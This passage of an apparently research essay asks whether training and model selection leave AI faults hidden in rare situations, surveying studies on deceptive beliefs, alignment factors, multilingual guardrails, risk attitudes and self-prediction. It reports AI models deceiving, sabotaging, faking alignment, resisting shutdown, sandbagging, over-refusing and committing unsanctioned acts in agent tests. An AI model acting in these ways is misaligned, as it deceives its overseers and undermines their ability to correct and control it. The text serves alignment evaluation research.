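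Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its alignment score is positive and its true value is negative. If the two are unrelated, chance makes a quarter of all beliefs deceptive. Selection raised this to about 35% in the simplest version of the model, since it favours high alignment scores whatever the true value. When the two matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. The strength of selection affected how fast the population settled much more than where it settled.

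Better testing helped only when methods were combined. On its own, adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value. Steadily improving the match between alignment scores and true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell. Combining both methods with random changes to the beliefs reduced the share by 8.7 points and left test scores roughly unchanged.

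The simulation treats beliefs as separate items with fixed values, so it assumes the independence that Medawar's logic requires and cannot test whether real models have it. It is more useful for illustrating how a developer who picks a model for its coding ability also inherits everything else that changed during the same training, including changes that no test covered.

### How training differs from mutation

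Mutations occur regardless of whether they help the organism, whereas a training update is calculated to reduce the error on particular examples and usually adjusts a great many weights at once. This weakens the case for accumulation in one respect, because a change to so much of the model is likely to affect common situations too, where developers can catch it. For example, if harmless fine-tuning made a model stop refusing harmful requests, anyone who tried a few would notice.

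In another respect, directed updates make the supply of faults much larger, because the side effects of training are partly systematic and the same data can produce the same fault each time. Ai2 trained Tülu 3 in three sizes, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, on the same fine-tuning examples. Murray and colleagues tested for three accidental cues and found that all three sizes had learned them. A fault that comes from a dataset may arise in almost every training run that uses it, compared with once in 100,000 runs for a new fault in the earlier worked example.

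A fault that comes from the training data does not need to spread slowly from parent to offspring, because every model trained on that data acquires it at once. The thousands of rounds that accumulation would take in the worked example are therefore no longer an obstacle to the argument. Selecting among those models cannot remove the fault, since they all have it. The process then looks less like Medawar's gradual accumulation and more like an inherited disease that reappears in each generation from the same source. The fault is also easier to fix, because repairing the dataset protects every later model trained on it.

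Model families are few and closely related, which mostly strengthens the mutation-accumulation argument, because chance has more effect in small populations. The industry may have only a handful of main lines. With ten competing lines, a fault that made a model 5% less likely to leave successors could easily spread by luck.

Faults can also pass between model families through training text. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the answers in OLMo 2's data by how strongly they matched the harmful behaviour. Accepted answers from one model, InternLM-2.5-20B, were more than twice as likely as the average accepted answer to be among the top 3,000. Text from one laboratory's model had therefore helped to produce a fault in another's. GPT-4o's grading also contributed, because it had rated those answers above refusals.

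Shared ancestry also undermines the test that Austad and Hoffman describe, in which faults that recur across lineages point to trade-offs. If several AI models share a fault, the cause may be a trade-off or just that the models learned from the same text.

The strongest reason to doubt the argument is that developers can create rare situations on purpose. Natural selection can act on a late-acting gene only when an animal lives long enough to show its effects, but a developer can write the relevant examples in an afternoon. After training on 100 harmless examples had undone a model's refusals, Guo and colleagues restored them with ten safety examples, which reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero on their test. Even after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. If other dispositions are as easy to repair, selection in rare situations could be very strong wherever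 developers choose to apply it.

They have to choose the right situations, however. The experiments on conditional misalignment found that good examples in one context can leave a fault in place in another. SURF and the clustering method used on OLMo 2 help by revealing faults nobody had listed. But SURF builds its prompts from features of ordinary fine-tuning requests and examines only single replies, while the clusters came from a sample of everyday conversations. Neither is likely to produce a situation in which an assistant has spent hours on a task and has sole control of the backups.

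## Whether a model's ordinary conduct predicts its conduct in rare situations

Developers cannot test a model in every rare situation, so they must often guess how it would behave there from how it behaves elsewhere. The experiments on narrow training changed one model at a time and measured what else changed. But developers and customers also choose among finished models. Choosing by ordinary conduct protects them in rare situations only if the models that behave better in ordinary situations also tend to behave better in rare ones.

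### One factor behind 37 behaviours

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine companies in 904 staged conversations that make good conduct difficult. In one, a user wants help with an investor pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites past success as a founder when the model objects. In another, questions about passwords start out harmless and progress step by step to breaking into someone else's account. The conversations cover 37 behaviours, from flattery to long-term sabotage. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

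Average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. About 95% of the correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive, and the mean correlation was 0.54.

Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation among models. The first combination captured 60.2% of the variation, and the second only 7.8%. They call the first a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor that psychologists find in mental tests, where people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. A behaviour's correlation with the factor, called its loading, was 0.963 for strategic deception and 0.928 for long-term sabotage.

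These correlations can be used in the breeder's formula for correlated response, where the slope equals the correlation if every score is in standard deviations. A customer who picks a model one standard deviation better than average on one behaviour can therefore expect it to be about 0.54 standard deviations better than average on another. The best of 24 models on one behaviour would typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on that behaviour and about one above the mean on another. For the best of three, the figures would be only 0.85 and 0.46.

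If conduct in rare situations belonged to the same factor, choosing on everyday conduct would give useful but partial protection.

### What else could produce the factor

The analysis used only 24 models to study 37 behaviours, and Petrova and Burden accept that the details may not hold up in a larger sample. But the first component was about four times as large as random data would usually produce, so it is clearer that some common factor exists than what causes it.

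Capability is one possible cause, since more capable models may identify the appropriate response more often. The general factor correlated at 0.72 with capability among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If capability affects each behaviour only through the general factor, a rough calculation puts the average correlation between behaviours at about 0.36 among equally capable models. That lower figure is probably the better guide for a developer comparing candidate versions of one model.

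Differences in how carefully companies train their models may also explain part of the correlations. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, and a company that trains carefully against deception probably trains carefully against manipulation too. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that this could produce the correlations even if the behaviours were unrelated inside a model. They also suggest that training on one property may improve others, but a comparison of finished models cannot show this, because it measures only whether the properties correlate.

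A third possibility is that the judge scored every behaviour according to its general impression of the conversation. Opus 4.5's scores agreed well with those of human raters on 50 conversations, with a correlation of 0.84. But the judge and the raters seldom agreed on which faults had occurred, reaching only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges from OpenAI and Google ranked about 450 conversations much as Opus did, but they could also have scored from a general impression.

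The biggest limitation of this result is the choice of scenarios. All of them put the model under pressure, and none measures routine conduct or places the model in a rare and dangerous position, so the correlations relate one kind of staged test to another. Petrova and Burden propose that a model's general score might predict its conduct in untested situations. This seems plausible for similar conversations, but their data do not cover an assistant that has worked alone for hours and controls the backups.

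A model can also score well overall but poorly in a particular area. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.69 and 3.66 overall, but only 1.67 and 1.56 on protecting private data. Even Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored only 3.36 when an attacker had written the opening words of its reply.

### Self-preservation and other exceptions

One behaviour, self-preservation, had a negative loading (−0.113). The self-preservation scenarios test how a model responds to shutdown or modification, for example by asking whether it would want people to remove a switch that can turn it off instantly. A score of 5 means that the model supports human control, so models with better conduct overall supported it very slightly less. In one passage, Petrova and Burden interpret the sign the opposite way.

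With 24 models, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.49 and 0.30 could produce this result, so the minus sign means little. But that range excludes 0.54, the average correlation between pairs of behaviours. Choosing a model for its good conduct elsewhere would apparently do little to get one with a better attitude to being switched off.

This could be important because resistance to shutdown is rare in ordinary use and could do enormous harm. Petrova and Burden suggest that a useful agent has to pursue its goals despite obstacles, while a controllable one has to stop when told. If so, selection for usefulness could favour resistance to shutdown, which would be a case of antagonistic pleiotropy. But the question about the switch concerns what a model would prefer, which may have little to do with what it would do. Other high-stakes behaviours did load on the general factor, at 0.737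 for power-seeking and 0.789 for pretending to be aligned during a test.

Several of the other weak loadings have a more mundane explanation. On four of the six behaviours with the weakest loadings after self-preservation, nearly every model scored close to 5. These four included deliberate underperformance on tests (loading 0.232) and acceptance of corrections (0.468). When all models do almost equally well, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, so the correlations shrink.

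The same problem would affect any failure that is rare even in tests. If every model passed a sabotage test 99 times out of 100, the scores would hardly differ, so a weak correlation with everyday honesty would be no evidence about whether sabotage and everyday honesty are coupled.

### From English to other languages

Comparing languages is a more natural test of whether good conduct carries over, because developers test far more in English than in Swahili. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave the same harmful requests to 16 models in ten languages. They ran most models at several randomness settings, 61 configurations in all, and collected 1.9 million answers.

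Configurations that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused others. The largest factor in the data was 7.37 times as large as the second, and the researchers conclude that models refuse different kinds of harmful requests mainly through one shared mechanism. On a second set of requests the ratio was 3.31, barely above the threshold of 3 they had set for treating the data as single-factor.

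They also estimated how far individual languages and requests depart from the shared pattern. In their model, the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On one side, θ is the configuration's general safety and δ is its adjustment for the language. On the other, β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language, and τ is any further difficulty of that request in that language. The last quantity, α, describes how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones. If α is 1 and general safety exceeds difficulty by 2, the answer is safe 88% of the time. A τ of 1 lowers that to 73%.

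δ and τ were not both zero, so general safety did not determine everything. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict, but 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English, including all 16 Grok configurations. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the other languages explains very little of this difference, since only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed incomprehension. A test only in English would therefore have made Grok look less safe than it was in Bengali, and would have missed the languages in which many GPT models failed most.

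The researchers also left out one language and predicted whether the answers in it were safe. A randomly chosen safe answer then had an 87.5% chance of receiving a higher predicted probability of safety than an unsafe one, compared with 94.0% when the model had data from every language. This is encouraging for predicting conduct in untested situations, but the test was fairly easy. The requests had the same meaning in every language, so the researchers already knew which ones were difficult. A new situation may also involve new requests.

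Group behaviour may carry over less well. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents and instructed a growing share of them to act safely. In English, this lowered his index of harmful group behaviour by 1.84 standard deviations, but in Japanese it raised the index by 0.77. The improvement in English appeared in all three model families he tested, whereas the reversal in Japanese depended on the model. Fukui devised the index himself, and other researchers would need to replicate the result before anyone relied on it. It raises the possibility that an instruction that makes conduct safer in common situations could make it worse in rarer ones.

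### Attitudes to risk

Willingness to take risks might be one of the general dispositions that link small decisions to large ones. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six models and 100 people on flying a drone past obstacles, judging how urgently patients need care, and investing money. In each task they recorded the model's estimate of the danger and then how boldly it acted, to separate its attitude to risk from that estimate.

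Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the medical and financial tasks. The rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33 with Grok included and 1 without it, but a customer who had tested Grok only on medicine and finance would have had no reason to exclude it. Grok had also been less consistent than the others within a task, which might have been a warning.

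Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) covered more situations in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They offered nine models a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble with two equally likely results, and varied the sure outcome until each model switched. The choices involved money, abstract tokens and computing power, and some came with detailed stories about farming, medicine or the model's own freedom to act.

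Models' choices with small sums did not reliably predict their choices with large ones. GPT-5.6 Sol would give up none of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk when that value was $10, but about 8% when it was $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share rose from about 10% to 24%. Two smaller open models barely changed. Most users probably want greater caution at higher stakes, but tests with only small sums would have missed the increase in the first two models.

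The stories rarely changed the newer models' choices. The team compared each model's choice in 21 conditions with the choice it would make if given only the numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each departed from that baseline in only one condition, an investment decision for a pension fund. Among their predecessors, the stories changed GPT-4o's choices in 10 conditions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13.

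Claude Opus 5 was the main exception among the newest models. It became more cautious in nine of the 13 stories, especially when its own autonomy, influence, energy supply or computing power was at stake. In the eight token conditions, which had little or no story, it stayed close to its baseline. A tester who used only the token gambles would have concluded that context hardly affects Opus 5 and missed its caution about its own power, which in this case was reassuring.

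Mikaelson and colleagues think that the newer models are consistent because they increasingly follow one procedure, calculating the average payoff of each option and choosing the option with the larger one. Older models usually did this calculation correctly too, but more often chose against its result because of the story. This consistency may not hold outside the laboratory, because an assistant deciding whether to break through a security barrier will seldom be given the odds and payoffs. The gambles in this study also always had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues note that the very unlikely, extreme outcomes most relevant to safety remain untested.

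Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of the questions that it had to be excluded. In the story about autonomy, the refusal rate was 89% when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reasons, so they may reflect the filter more than the model. Still, whether the system as a whole answered the user in this story depended almost entirely on the order of two sentences.

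### Traits and situations

Psychologists have long argued about whether people have stable characters. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence and found that broad personality traits predict rather badly what people do in particular situations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites his book and reports that correlations between traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20.

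Situationists, who took Mischel's side, pointed to experiments in which trivial circumstances changed how people behaved. People were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics questioned the experiments or redefined character traits to allow for the situation.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with four language models. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant and morally irrelevant to the decision that followed. A model might read about a foul smell and then choose whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

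After an unpleasant story, the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the right action in clear-cut cases fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the probability, so much of that fall was not due to unpleasantness. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one lowered it by at most slightly more than 10 points in any model. Three of the four models were small, with 3 to 4 billion weights, and GPT-4.1, the only large one, often showed no significant change. These results show that situations can affect how small models choose, but they are weak evidence about the models that companies put in charge of important work.

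Some behaviours depend more on the situation than others. Kocielnik and colleagues ran 11 models under dozens of combinations of settings and opening instructions, once in a conversation that began with a questionnaire and once in a fresh conversation. They checked whether the combinations that produced more of a behaviour in one conversation also did so in the other. The correlation was 0.98 for unconscious bias, 0.45 for honesty about confidence, and −0.02 for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with others). Sycophancy seemed to depend almost wholly on what was already in the conversation. A developer could therefore learn much more from an ordinary test of bias than from one of sycophancy.

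### Consistent averages and single acts

The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure, just as a single question makes a poor exam. He averaged people's behaviour over many days and found the averages far more consistent than behaviour on single days.

The arithmetic is straightforward. Suppose a person's conduct on any two occasions correlates at r, and compare the average of n occasions with the average of n others. The two averages will correlate at

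nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The correlation between an average and one further act is the square root of r times that figure. In the table, r is 0.2, close to the limit Kocielnik and colleagues report for people.

| Occasions averaged, n | Correlation with another average | Correlation with a single act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

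As a tester observes more occasions, averages of behaviour become almost perfectly consistent, but their correlation with a single act never exceeds 0.45. So Mischel and Epstein could both be right. In Petrova and Burden's study, each behaviour's score is an average over about 24 conversations, so the general alignment factor also describes averages and would predict behaviour in a single conversation much less well.

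Rare acts are even harder to predict. Suppose half of all models delete records without permission once in 1,000 runs and the other half once in 10,000. A model's group would then capture everything relevant about its disposition. But the correlation between its group and whether it deletes records without permission in any one run would be only about 0.02, because nearly all runs in both groups have no such deletion.

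Knowing which half a model belongs to would still be very valuable, because a customer who chose only from the better half would suffer a tenth as many deletions as one who chose from the worse half. To select against a rare fault, a developer needs to know which models have the lower rate, but doesn't need to predict when the next failure will come. The low correlations in this literature are therefore weaker evidence against a shared character than they first appear, provided that ordinary conduct does separate the two halves.

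### Knowing where a model will fail

A general factor ranks models from better to worse but does not show in which situations a given model will fail. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to predict the conditions in which a model would do worse. They used nine existing tests of behaviors such as sycophancy, cheating for rewards and lying under pressure, each with many conditions. In the sycophancy test, the conditions are academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject when the user objects.

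Nine models were tested, three of them both with and without reasoning. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own forecast, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own forecast, after reading its results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Its own forecast, after reading the exact test questions | 0.24 |
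| Its forecast for AI agents in general, after reading the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts for themselves, after reading the same questions | 0.35 |
| Its behaviour in newly written scenarios of the same kind | 0.14 |
| Other models' measured behaviour in the same conditions | 0.53 |

The first five rows give little reason to ask a model how it would behave in rare situations. Models predicted AI agents in general about as well as they predicted themselves, so their knowledge seems to be about AI assistants as a class. Their forecasts were also more flattering when the question was about themselves. Kocielnik and colleagues likewise found that models' stated intentions matched their sycophantic behaviour fairly well within the same conversation (a correlation of 0.47) but not at all across separate ones (−0.07). For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Over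 the whole set of tasks, only two of the 11 models were reliably consistent across conversations.

The result for newly written scenarios is more worrying, because staging situations is the main advantage developers have over natural selection. Blandfort and Pawar had scenarios written to resemble each condition, but the model's behaviour in them hardly helped to predict its behaviour in the original test. Showing the scenario writer the exact questions did not improve the predictions. The exception was a test of harmful conduct by agents, where the correlation was 0.56. In general, a staged situation that looks right may fail to reproduce the features that matter.

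The best guide to a model's behaviour in a given situation was how other models behaved in it, since many situations are difficult for every model. This guide was least reliable for agents that had to follow a policy over many steps. There, up to 97% of the variation that the tests could reliably measure was peculiar to the individual model, though this is an upper limit and depends on which models the researchers compared. Serious failures seem most likely in multi-step work of this kind, and one model's record there may be little help in predicting where another will go wrong.

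### Unsanctioned acts in unusual tests

The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that AI agents had committed unsanctioned acts in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) in an unusual test setting. With so few runs, the true rate in that setting could be roughly 5% to 14%, so such acts were evidently not rare there. We cannot tell from this count how the same agents behaved in ordinary work, or whether that behavior gave any warning.

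To find out, researchers would have to check what earlier alignment assessments concluded about the same models. A favourable assessment followed by unsanctioned acts would fit Medawar's pattern of a fault confined to rare situations. It would equally fit a general fault that the assessment measured badly, perhaps because the assessment used short conversations and the later test used long tasks with software tools.

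One model is not enough to show whether ordinary conduct predicts conduct in rare situations, because measuring a correlation requires several models, each with an earlier assessment and a count from the same unusual test. Each model would also need more than 122 runs, since with that many a tester could usually distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 1%, but not from one of 4%.
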